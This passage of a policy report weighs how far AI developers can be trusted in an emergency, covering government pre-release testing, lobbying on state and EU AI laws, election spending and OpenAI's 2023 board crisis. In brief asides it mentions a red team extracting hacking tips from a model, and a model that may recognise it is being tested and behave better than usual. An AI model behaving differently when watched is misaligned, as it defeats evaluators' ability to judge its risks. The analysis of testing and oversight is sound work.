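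Later disclosures are consistent with Politico's account. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (May 2024) mentions tests on one frontier model before its deployment and "real engagement" from the leading companies. The model was probably Google's Gemini Ultra, since TIME later reported that the institute had tested it in advance. TIME also lists OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but both came out after Politico's story. The denials could also be true. OpenAI or Anthropic might have shared an unfinished model that spring and released it months later, and "access" could mean anything from a few hours with an early version to weeks with the final one.

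To settle the dispute, an outsider would need to know what the companies agreed in private and when each model reached the testers, but the British government will not disclose this. In January 2026 a parliamentary questioner assumed that Google DeepMind had provided Gemini 3 before release, and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that, because of commercial and security sensitivities, the government does not give "a running commentary" on which models it can test (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

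As a result, the public usually learns about early access when a company announces it. OpenAI and Anthropic described the institute's tests of o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in documents that accompanied those releases. Google took five months to disclose that the institute had not received Gemini 2.5 Pro until after its release. The known tests are therefore a minimum, and a company that announces none may have refused access or granted it secretly.

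The companies' silence about the promise itself is more telling. If they had never agreed to early testing, Clark and Clegg could have said so when Politico asked, but neither did. The companies may not have wanted to contradict the prime minister during negotiations. Still, they must have known that many people believed they had made the commitment, and they didn't correct that belief while it benefited them. Sunak also benefited, because he got his announcement. A similar ambiguity in an emergency plan would be much more harmful, because each side might find out only during the emergency that the other had understood the plan differently.

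### Written agreements and a growing number of tests

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum with the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the memoranda set up a framework for the institute to receive major new models before and after public release. The memoranda are not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*), but unlike the Bletchley statement, they specify which government body should get access and when.

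Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with CAISI in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to follow the commerce secretary's directives. Neither announcement names Meta.

By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that companies had not released. This is encouraging, but the number is hard to interpret. NIST says the agreements cover tests before release, tests after release and other research, and then counts "more than 40 such evaluations". Readers cannot tell how many came before release, how long each took or whether any company changed its plans as a result.

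The announcement gives more detail about the quality of the access. Developers "frequently" provide CAISI with models whose safeguards have been reduced or removed, and the agreements support testing in classified environments. Evaluators from other parts of the government can take part. Under the British arrangements of 2024, by contrast, testers connected to the companies' own computers, so they could not type in anything classified. They asked about a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one, reasoning that a model able to give expert help with the first could also help with the second.

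However, Britain has more capacity to use its access than the United States. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), UK AISI has about 100 employees and £360 million in government funding, while CAISI was due to receive about $10 million in 2026. A testing body with few staff may be unable to test a model thoroughly even if the company provides it early enough.

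### Executive Order 14409 and the unpublished framework

The voluntary framework in Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 is another route to early access. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), allowed 60 days to design the framework and gave the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, only a consulting role.

Under the order, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using the classified cyber tests the order called for. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government select together. These partners get the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

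The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, though news reports often described them as 30 days before public release. If the public gets the model later than the partners do, officials could have it for more than 30 days before public release. But 30 days is a maximum, so a developer that offered two days would still be taking part. The order also defines covered models by their cyber capabilities alone, so a model that was unusually helpful for making a biological weapon might not qualify.

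The order does not authorize mandatory licensing, although an earlier draft would have required 90 days of testing, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*. But that same month, officials forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A company might reasonably doubt how voluntary the framework is. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls it a de facto licensing system.

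The White House still has not published the framework, although an official said in August that it had met its deadline (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and later sued (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In September the government handed over 132 pages, which revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

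Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to the framework, the names of the trusted partners, the legal authority for the scheme, and the terms on which companies join a related clearinghouse called GOLD EAGLE. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it had found 30 records totaling 60 pages and would release none of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that the records include a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The office cited exemptions for classified information, material protected by other laws, and privileged internal documents. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the refusal came despite an agreement with the nonprofit in September.

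There are decent reasons to keep part of this secret. If the NSA published its tests, companies could train models to score below the threshold, and hostile governments would learn which capabilities worry American officials. The case for hiding the scheme's legal basis, or how long testers normally get, seems weaker. Conner lists other unknowns, including which models the framework covers, who has been allowed to read it, and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last of these matters a great deal to Britain because nearly all the models UK AISI wants to test belong to American companies.

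### Grading the access that testers get

"The government had early access" can describe very different arrangements. Six questions help to tell them apart.

| Question | Good access | Poor access |
|---|---|---|
| How many days before release did testers get the model? | Several weeks, so that the company can fix problems and testers can check the repairs | A day or two, or only after release |
| Which version did they test? | The one the company released, or one very close to it | An early version that the company went on to improve |
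| Did the model have its safeguards on or off? | Testers tried it both ways | Only on |
| How much could testers learn about the model? | Its weights, its training and its use inside the company | Only its answers to their questions |
| Could they publish what they found? | Yes, apart from details that would help attackers | Only if the company agreed |
| Could they delay the release? | Yes, by law or contract | No |

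"Unknown" should be an answer of its own, because guessing would hide how little companies and governments disclose.

A few days can be enough to find serious problems. In the spring of 2026, the UK institute's red team took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model, according to The Star. Fixing such a weakness and testing the fix takes longer. Counting the days of access before release can also mislead, because a company may use a model internally for months before selling it. For an emergency that begins inside the company, it is more useful to count the days testers had before employees started giving the model real work.

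The version tested matters because models can improve quickly. About a month after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills, UK AISI tested a newer version. It completed a simulated cyberattack that no model had finished before, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Officials who relied on the first results would have underestimated the newer version.

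Testing with the safeguards on shows how hard it is for an ordinary criminal to misuse the model. With the safeguards off, testers can measure what the model could do for someone who stole the weights and removed the safeguards. Testers need to run both kinds of test because an emergency could involve either situation.

The depth of access matters partly because it affects what testers can rule out. Geoffrey Irving, the UK institute's chief scientist, told TIME that the science of evaluation was not strong enough to exclude all risks, and that some experiments were possible only inside the companies. A model may also recognize that it is being tested and behave better than usual, which testers will struggle to notice if they see only its answers.

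The table below applies the six questions to two of the UK institute's tests. Google gave the institute Gemini Ultra before release. In April 2026 the institute received Mythos Preview, which Anthropic did not make public because of fears about the model's hacking ability.

| Question | Gemini Ultra | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Days before release | Before release, number unknown | No public release when the institute reported its results |
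| Version | Unknown | The preview, then a newer version in May |
| Safeguards | Unknown | Unknown |
| Depth | No weights; testers questioned the model on Google's computers, and Google kept no logs of the tests | No information about how Anthropic trained it |
| Publication | The institute did not name the model; TIME revealed the test in January 2025 | Results six days after Anthropic's announcement |
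| Power to delay | None | None |

The Gemini Ultra test produced little information the public could use. Two people with knowledge of the test told TIME that it found no significant new risks. That may well be right, but outsiders couldn't check. The agreement about logs was an achievement because it made it harder for a company to study the government's questions and adjust a model to pass them. But the institute had to trust the company to keep its word, since the tests ran on the company's machines.

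The findings of the Mythos test were published much more satisfactorily. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* gave security experts an independent account within a week and called the model a step up from earlier ones. The institute was the only government body outside the United States to get the model, so other countries had to rely on its findings. The result also suited Anthropic, because its decision to hold the model back looked wiser once a government had confirmed how capable it was. Sharing the model is therefore weaker evidence of Anthropic's trustworthiness than it would be if the company had expected the results to embarrass it.

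The institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, according to The Star, and companies have continued to give it models. Xander Davies, who leads the red team, says the companies try to fix the problems and report back. This kind of repeated contact probably prepares both sides for an emergency better than a summit statement does.

Neither test gave the institute any power to delay a release. Irving told TIME that the institute wants to preserve its relationships with the companies, and that this is hard to avoid "in a purely voluntary regime". A tester who could lose access has a reason to be tactful when the findings are bad. Officials who rely on the institute's advice in an emergency should therefore ask what it told the company in private, as well as reading what it published.

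## Reading lobbying and election spending as evidence of intent

Companies give government testers access voluntarily because few laws require it, and they spend a good deal of money trying to influence future laws. That spending alone is weak evidence of how they would behave in an emergency. Opposing a bill is lawful and can be sincere, and a company that fights a badly written bill might still switch off a dangerous model within minutes. Another company might support every safety bill because it expects compliance to be harder for its competitors.

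Lobbying is stronger evidence of intent when a company takes one position in public and another in private, because integrity depends on actions matching words. It is also stronger evidence when the company opposes duties that officials would rely on in an emergency: reporting incidents, protecting employees who raise the alarm, and being able to halt a model. To test a case, an assessor needs the company's public statements, the letter or paper it sent to legislators, the text of the bill when it was sent, and any alternative the company proposed. Legislators amend bills, so an objection that was fair in June may be out of date by August.

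### OpenAI and the EU AI Act

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the US Senate that the government should license the most capable models. A month later, *OpenAI Lobbied E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) revealed documents showing that the company had tried to weaken Europe's AI Act. OpenAI had argued to European officials in 2022 that general-purpose systems should not count as "high-risk", a category with strict legal duties. *OpenAI Begged for AI Regulation and Then Lobbied to Water It Down* (Today's General Counsel, 2023) reports that several of the company's proposed amendments ended up in the law's text.

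The gap between OpenAI's lobbying and Altman's testimony is real but narrower than the headlines suggest. OpenAI made its case to the officials before it released ChatGPT, and Altman testified after GPT-4 came out, so the company may have changed its mind in between. Its argument was also defensible, because the Act sorted systems by use, and the same model can write poems or screen job applicants. Microsoft and Google had made much the same argument.

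However, accepting OpenAI's argument would have moved duties from the company that trains a model to the companies that build products with it. Those companies could do little in an emergency because they don't have the weights or most of the logs. The final Act did put some duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, including reporting serious incidents. In 2025, the European Commission published a code of practice for meeting these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Meta must still obey the Act, but its refusal is more relevant to emergency planning than OpenAI's 2022 arguments.

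### California's SB 1047

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to develop and required safety tests before release, according to McKay's *OpenAI Joins Opposition to California's AI Safety Bill*. Digital Insurance's *OpenAI says California's controversial AI bill will hurt innovation* reports that developers would have had to be able to shut their models down, take "reasonable care" to prevent catastrophe, and send the state's attorney general a statement of compliance. The final bill also gave them 72 hours to report a safety incident and protected employees who reported dangers to the state. Officials would want nearly all of these duties in force during an emergency.

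| Company | What it told legislators or the governor | How this compares with the final bill |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | In July, that it would support an amended bill; in August, that the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Legislators dropped a planned state agency and limited lawsuits before any harm, but the state could still sue over an imminent threat |
| Google | Objections, earlier in the summer | The bill still included the new agency when Google wrote |
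| Meta | That the bill would discourage companies from releasing model weights | The duty to shut down covered only copies the developer controlled, though a developer might still have been liable for harm after release |
| OpenAI | On 21 August, that regulation should be federal and the bill would drive talent away | Legislators had already agreed the main changes |

OpenAI's letter looks worst in this comparison. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, argued that only a "clear federal framework" would preserve America's lead over rivals such as China. Wiener replied that the letter did not criticize a single provision and acknowledged that companies could implement the bill, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). A company worried about the bill's drafting would normally suggest changes, as Anthropic did. Altman had also asked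 Congress for licensing, a stronger power than anything in SB 1047. In OpenAI's defence, he had asked for federal licensing, and the letter repeated the company's support for federal regulation (OpenAI, 2024).

Anthropic's letters are better evidence of its intent, but they don't show strong support for the bill. The company proposed amendments that weakened the state's ability to act before anyone was hurt, when an order to stop would be most useful. Even after legislators adopted many of them, Dario Amodei told the governor that he was not certain the bill was worth its costs.

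People with no AI company to protect also opposed SB 1047. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener that the bill focused too much on hypothetical dangers and too little on harms that AI was already causing. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce cited her letter when it urged Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill. Lofgren represents part of Silicon Valley, but she had studied the bill herself. Elon Musk supported it even though it would have covered xAI. Newsom vetoed it that September, arguing that it singled out models for their cost and size regardless of how people used them. Because opinion was so divided, an assessor can't treat opposition to SB 1047 as a sign of bad faith.

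### SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, which addressed most of the complaints about the earlier bill's drafting. Anthropic endorsed the new bill, which would require large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report critical incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, and not retaliate against whistleblowers. It included no duty to shut a model down and no general liability for catastrophes.

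OpenAI wrote to Newsom that August, proposing instead that California treat a company as compliant if it had signed the European code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had done both. But its agreement with the federal testers was not legally binding, and reports under the European code go to Brussels. So California's emergency officials could have lost their right to hear about an incident from a company based in San Francisco. OpenAI had a fair point about duplicate paperwork, but its proposal would have weakened the duty most relevant to an emergency. Newsom signed the bill in September, and OpenAI and Meta then spoke well of it.

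New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required developers to report incidents within 72 hours. After industry lobbying, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing it in December. The changes removed the ban on release and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, but kept the 72-hour deadline. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the result and called for a federal law.

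### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

SB 53 also came up in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI over its plan to become a more conventional for-profit company. In 2025 OpenAI's lawyers sent subpoenas to at least seven nonprofits that had criticized the company, according to NBC News. One was Encode, a small group that had sponsored SB 53 and filed a brief on Musk's side. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said a sheriff's deputy came to his home with a subpoena demanding his private messages about SB 53, including those with legislators and former OpenAI employees.

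Kwon replied that Encode had involved itself in the lawsuit, that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding its critics and whether Musk was behind them, and that such subpoenas are routine. He also said OpenAI had not opposed SB 53. His explanation accounts for the questions about Musk reasonably well, but it is less convincing about the messages on SB 53, which had little to do with a lawsuit over OpenAI's corporate structure. Even Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

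The subpoenas matter for emergencies because outsiders often learn what happens inside a company from former employees and small campaign groups. If these people fear that talking about safety could lead lawyers to demand their messages, they will probably talk about it less. Officials would then depend even more on what the company chose to tell them.

### The campaign to override state laws

Many developers want one federal law that replaces state rules on AI. The House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing such rules in May 2025, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Minkin (2025) describes the ban as heavily backed by Big Tech, and counts $36 million in federal lobbying by eight large technology companies in the first half of that year. Amodei publicly opposed the ban. In March, OpenAI had asked the White House for relief from state rules for companies that voluntarily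 cooperated with the federal government.

In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order creating a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*, by Issue One, a group that campaigns against money in politics, calls the order a moratorium on AI regulation. That overstates the order's effect, since a president cannot repeal a state law by executive order.

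The industry has a strong case for national rules. Each state could define an incident differently and set its own form and deadline. California already allows 15 days for most reports, while New York allows 72 hours. During an emergency, a company's engineers should be containing the problem while one federal office, staffed at all hours, passes their report to everyone who needs it. State officials also lack the classified intelligence that might explain an attack. Some state bills have been badly drafted, as even sympathetic legislators have admitted.

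The 2025 ban was weak because it put nothing in place of the state rules. Ten years is a long time to go without a duty to report incidents, even though the ban's supporters could say that Congress would have time to act. An assessor should therefore ask any company that wants a federal law which federal bill it supports. Federal lawmakers had introduced at least 99 bills related to AI by October 2026, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) by POGO, a watchdog group in Washington. A company that supports a bill with duties to report incidents and protect whistleblowers is asking for better regulation, while one that supports only the clause that cancels state laws is asking for less regulation.

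Anthropic has gone furthest in asking for statutory rules. In July 2026 it called for governments to be able to verify companies' safety claims, fine companies, and "slow or block the deployment" of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe (Anthropic, 2026). The Commerce Department had lifted export controls on two of Anthropic's models three weeks earlier, so the company knew how such a power could hurt it. It could also gain if competitors had to meet standards it already met. Still, asking for the power to halt a model is stronger evidence of intent than general support for regulation, because officials could use that power against Anthropic.

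### What the companies spent on lobbying

Companies must report each quarter what they spend on lobbying Congress and federal agencies. The table uses Issue One's figures for 2025, the latest full year, except for Anthropic's figure, which comes from Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top*. The 2026 figures are from Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026).

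| Company | 2025 | Change from 2024 | April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.29 million | Up 8% | Nearly $6 million |
| Alphabet (Google) | $16.62 million | Up nearly 12% | $5.3 million |
| Microsoft | $10.1 million | Down 2% | About $3 million |
| Anthropic | $3.1 million | Up more than 330% | $1.97 million |
| OpenAI | $2.99 million | Up about 70% | $1.2 million |
| X (part of the same group as xAI) | $0.72 million | No change | $0.19 million |

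An assessor can learn almost nothing about safety from these totals. They cover every subject a company lobbies on, and Meta has lobbied on children's online safety as well as AI. They also don't show whether a company supported or opposed a measure. Anthropic spent slightly more than OpenAI in 2025 while supporting a California bill that OpenAI wanted to soften. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $3.53 million, more than in all of 2025, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*.

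The measured trend also depends on which tracker is used. POGO reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent $7.5 million from July to September 2026, a 23% increase on the previous quarter. That implies about $6.1 million for the earlier quarter, but Issue One's figures for the three companies add up to $4.4 million. Following one tracker over time is safer than combining two.

### Two networks in the 2026 elections

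Election money is easier to interpret because the groups that spend it say what they want. Most of it goes through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes two opposing networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws, while Public First wants stronger safeguards.

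Leading the Future's largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna also gave $25 million, according to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026). The Brockmans' donation was personal, so it's weaker evidence about OpenAI than an official company letter. But Brockman would presumably be involved if OpenAI had to decide whether to shut down a model.

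In 2026, Anthropic made two donations totalling $40 million to Public First Action, the nonprofit at the centre of the other network. Anthropic says the group cannot use either donation to influence the election of any candidate, but Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) presented the first as money for candidates. The restriction has some value, but if Anthropic pays for public education, other donors' money is free for campaigns. *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported that Amodei also gave $1 million of his own money to a super PAC in the network.

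The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, the New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act and ran for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the Democratic primary, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Some of the ads against him attacked his former job at the software company Palantir and its work for immigration enforcement, and did not mention AI. OpenAI had welcomed the RAISE Act in December, but by June money from its president, Greg Brockman, had helped pay for the campaign against Bores. Brockman and OpenAI may have disagreed, or the company may have welcomed the act out of politeness after a defeat.

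Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future gained little in policy. Other legislators may still have learned that writing a reporting law could bring millions of dollars in hostile advertising. Bores told The Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Bot Mutiny also notes that the network sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, a practice that a watchdog alleges broke federal disclosure rules.

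After the primaries, the industry became more cautious. In late October, Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the AI super PACs had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races. *Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (Anastasakos, 2026) reports that Meta took back $25 million in October of the $65 million it had put into its own political committees. Altman said that month that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

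The November results largely proved him right. Leading the Future lost all three competitive general-election races that Gage lists, including a Senate race in South Carolina. Most of the Democrats Public First supported won, and most of the Republicans it supported lost. Wiener, the author of SB 1047 and SB 53, won a seat in Congress with Public First's support.

Reading these results as a public verdict on AI safety would be a mistake. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, so many of Public First's candidates might have won anyway. In one poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) points out that more voters named other concerns, such as corruption and the cost of living.

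Win rates can mislead too. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) examined Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC that AI donors copied. Fairshake advertised a success rate of about 92%, but most of its wins came in races where its candidate was the favourite. It won all 74 of those races and only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

OpenAI, Anthropic and their leading executives and investors have funded opposing sides, but critics often describe the industry's money as if it all pushed one way. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) adds their money together to reach a total of more than $180 million. By Gage's count, super PACs that wanted more regulation spent $44.4 million on the elections, while those that wanted less spent $27.9 million.

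### How much weight to give this evidence

Lobbying deserves less weight than promises a company has kept to its own disadvantage, and much less than its conduct during a real incident. Policy staff can spend weeks carefully wording a lobbying letter. In an emergency, engineers and executives would make decisions within hours, and some may never have read the letter.

An assessor should give no weight to the size of a company's spending, but some weight to its opposition to an emergency duty, especially if that opposition continues after legislators have fixed the drafting. OpenAI's letter on SB 53 therefore counts against the company more than its letter on SB 1047. Its subpoena to Encode counts more than either letter because it put pressure on people who might raise an alarm. Anthropic's request for a power to block models counts in its favour, though less strongly because the power might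 bring it a commercial advantage. Trade associations' positions are also worth checking, since a company can stay silent while an association opposes a bill on its behalf.

This evidence is probably most useful for deciding what to put in writing. If a company has resisted a legal duty to report incidents, officials should include a reporting deadline and a named contact in any agreement that delegates authority to it. If the company has demanded its critics' messages, officials should set up a way for its employees to contact the government without the company's knowledge.

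## Testing whether leaders and boards can hold to a promise

A named contact at a developer is useful only while that person has the job and the authority to act. In an emergency, officials rely on a few individuals at the company, such as the chief executive, the head of security and whoever is on duty. They also rely on the board, which can overrule the chief executive and replace one who refuses to switch off a dangerous system.

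Boards formally have this power, but two recent cases suggest that it can be hard to use. OpenAI lost its chief executive in November 2023 and reinstated him within five days, and Nvidia lost its chief executive in November 2026 and reinstated him 11 days later. Both boards had already started looking for a permanent successor.

### Five days at OpenAI

In 2023 a nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business, and the nonprofit's directors owed their duty to its mission, not to investors. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no vote. The board had six members: Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders. The outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur.

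On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the outside directors dismissed Altman on a video call. Their public statement, quoted in TheWrap's *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President Quits After CEO Sam Altman’s Removal*, said that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered their work. They gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The directors also removed Brockman as chairman, and he quit as president the same afternoon. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) reported that three more people had left by the end of the day, including the research director, Jakub Pachocki. Microsoft learned of the dismissal only minutes before the public did.

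On Saturday, investors and senior staff pressed the board to bring Altman back. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told employees that the decision to remove Altman had nothing to do with malfeasance or with the company's financial, business, safety or security practices.

Altman went to the office on Sunday to negotiate. Murati, the interim chief executive, moved to rehire him (Fortune, 2023), so she was now working against the directors who had appointed her. That night they replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former head of the video site Twitch, who became OpenAI's third chief executive in three days.

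Early on Monday, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft. OpenAI's employees published a letter threatening to join them unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Microsoft had assured the employees that it would have jobs for all of them. About 500 people had signed the letter when it appeared, and by the evening 738 of roughly 770 had. Murati and Sutskever both signed, and Sutskever said he regretted his part in the dismissal.

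The two sides reached an agreement late on Tuesday. Altman returned as chief executive but not as a director, and accepted an investigation into what had happened. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chair of a new board that included Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary. Of the four directors who had dismissed Altman, only D'Angelo kept a seat.

OpenAI had three chief executives during those five days, so an official who called the chief executive could have reached a different person depending on the day. On the Monday, almost everyone who knew how to run the models was threatening to leave.

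### What the review and the sworn testimony added

Taylor and Summers oversaw the investigation and chose the law firm WilmerHale to conduct it, according to a December update from OpenAI (2023). The firm held dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024, OpenAI released a summary of the investigation, expressed full confidence in Altman and Brockman, and returned Altman to the board.

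WilmerHale attributed Altman's dismissal to a loss of trust between him and the directors. *OpenAI’s Altman Returns to Board After Probe Clears Him* (Bloomberg Law, 2024) reports that the firm ruled out concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances as the cause. The firm found that the directors had acted in good faith but had not foreseen how much the dismissal would destabilize the company. *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (Gerut, 2024) reports that they had also given Altman no chance to answer their concerns.

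*OpenAI has 'full confidence' in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*, an Associated Press story in the Hawaii Tribune-Herald, reports that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". This does not mean that they were wrong to remove him. A board may dismiss a chief executive even when his conduct does not require it, and most dismissals are probably of this kind.

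The review deserves moderate weight. WilmerHale had access to documents and witnesses that no journalist had. But the two directors who supervised it had joined the board in the deal that brought Altman back, and a finding that he had to leave would have restarted the crisis. OpenAI also didn't publish the full report, as OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) notes, so outsiders can't compare the summary with the evidence.

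Some of that evidence came out through Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Sutskever testified in October 2025 that he had written a 52-page memo about Altman at the request of the outside directors. The memo accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Sutskever said most of the supporting screenshots came from Murati. For at least a year, he had considered removing Altman, waiting until a majority of the directors were not obviously friendly with Altman. He also called the process rushed and the board inexperienced.

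Sutskever described talks that weekend about merging OpenAI with Anthropic, whose leaders would have run both companies. He recalled that Toner was the most supportive of the directors, which she has disputed. The talks failed. If they had succeeded, officials would have had to deal with a fourth set of leaders within a week.

The testimony makes the dismissal look better founded but worse managed than it did in 2023. The directors had a long written case from two of the company's most senior people, but they did not publish it or investigate it properly. The testimony has limits, though, because Sutskever had fallen out with Altman and much of what he passed on was second-hand.

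A jury rejected Musk's $150 billion claim in May 2026, according to *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026). The case was about OpenAI's corporate structure, so the verdict does not settle whether Altman had been candid or whether the directors were right to dismiss him.

### Why the directors lost

Many critics of OpenAI concluded that the board had legal authority but no practical power. Nobody successfully challenged the directors' right to dismiss Altman, but the directors lost because the staff could leave and Microsoft could hire them. The staff also had money at stake, since they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion. On this view, any board that threatens a developer's revenue should expect to lose in the same way, whatever its charter allows.

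Altman's supporters concluded instead that the directors used their authority badly and the company corrected the mistake. WilmerHale's criticisms of the process and Sutskever's testimony support this view. The directors asked 770 people to accept the loss of a popular leader without giving an example of what he had done. A warning might have given Altman time to organize against the board, but that doesn't explain why the directors stayed silent after the dismissal, when the staff were deciding whom to support.

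These two explanations are compatible. A better-prepared board might have won, but it still would have needed the consent of people who had no obligation to it. The directors did have enough bargaining power to make Altman accept an investigation and give up his board seat for more than three months.

Others regard the crisis as a personal dispute with little relevance to emergencies. The review's conclusion that safety was not the cause supports this view. Toner partly challenged that conclusion in 2024, saying that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes on several occasions. Even if she is mistaken, a dispute about candour is relevant to emergencies, because directors learn about a runaway system mainly from the chief executive and can't decide whether to shut it down if they don't believe what they hear.

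The personal reading is right that switching off a model is a much smaller step than dismissing a founder. A shutdown can be temporary, and engineers who can see agents attacking a hospital don't need a board to explain why the agents must stop. The crisis is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI's staff would refuse a shutdown order. It is much stronger evidence that a board could not quickly replace a popular chief executive who refused to give that order, so an emergency plan should not depend on a board doing so within hours.

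Changes of leadership can also undo a promise without a public fight. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years, to a team working on how to control AI systems more capable than people. Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team. Both left in May 2024, and the company disbanded it. Leike complained as he left that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the work, that the team had never received the promised computing power.

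OpenAI could answer that the four years had not ended and that other teams do similar research. The promise should probably be coded "impossible to verify from outside" under the scheme for voluntary commitments. But the two people with the strongest reasons to insist on the promise had left, and nobody outside the company knew who was now responsible for it.

### Who can overrule whom at OpenAI and Anthropic today

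In October 2025, OpenAI restructured its business as a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, owns a little under a quarter of the company but appoints all its directors and can remove them. OpenAI had to satisfy the attorneys general of California and Delaware before it could restructure. Under the terms it agreed with them, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding questions of safety and security.

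The main safeguard is the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the Foundation's board. Altman sat on the committee when OpenAI created it in May 2024, but left that September when the company made it independent. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee, which can require safety measures, up to halting the release of a model. This is an improvement on 2023 because the committee can stop a product without dismissing anyone.

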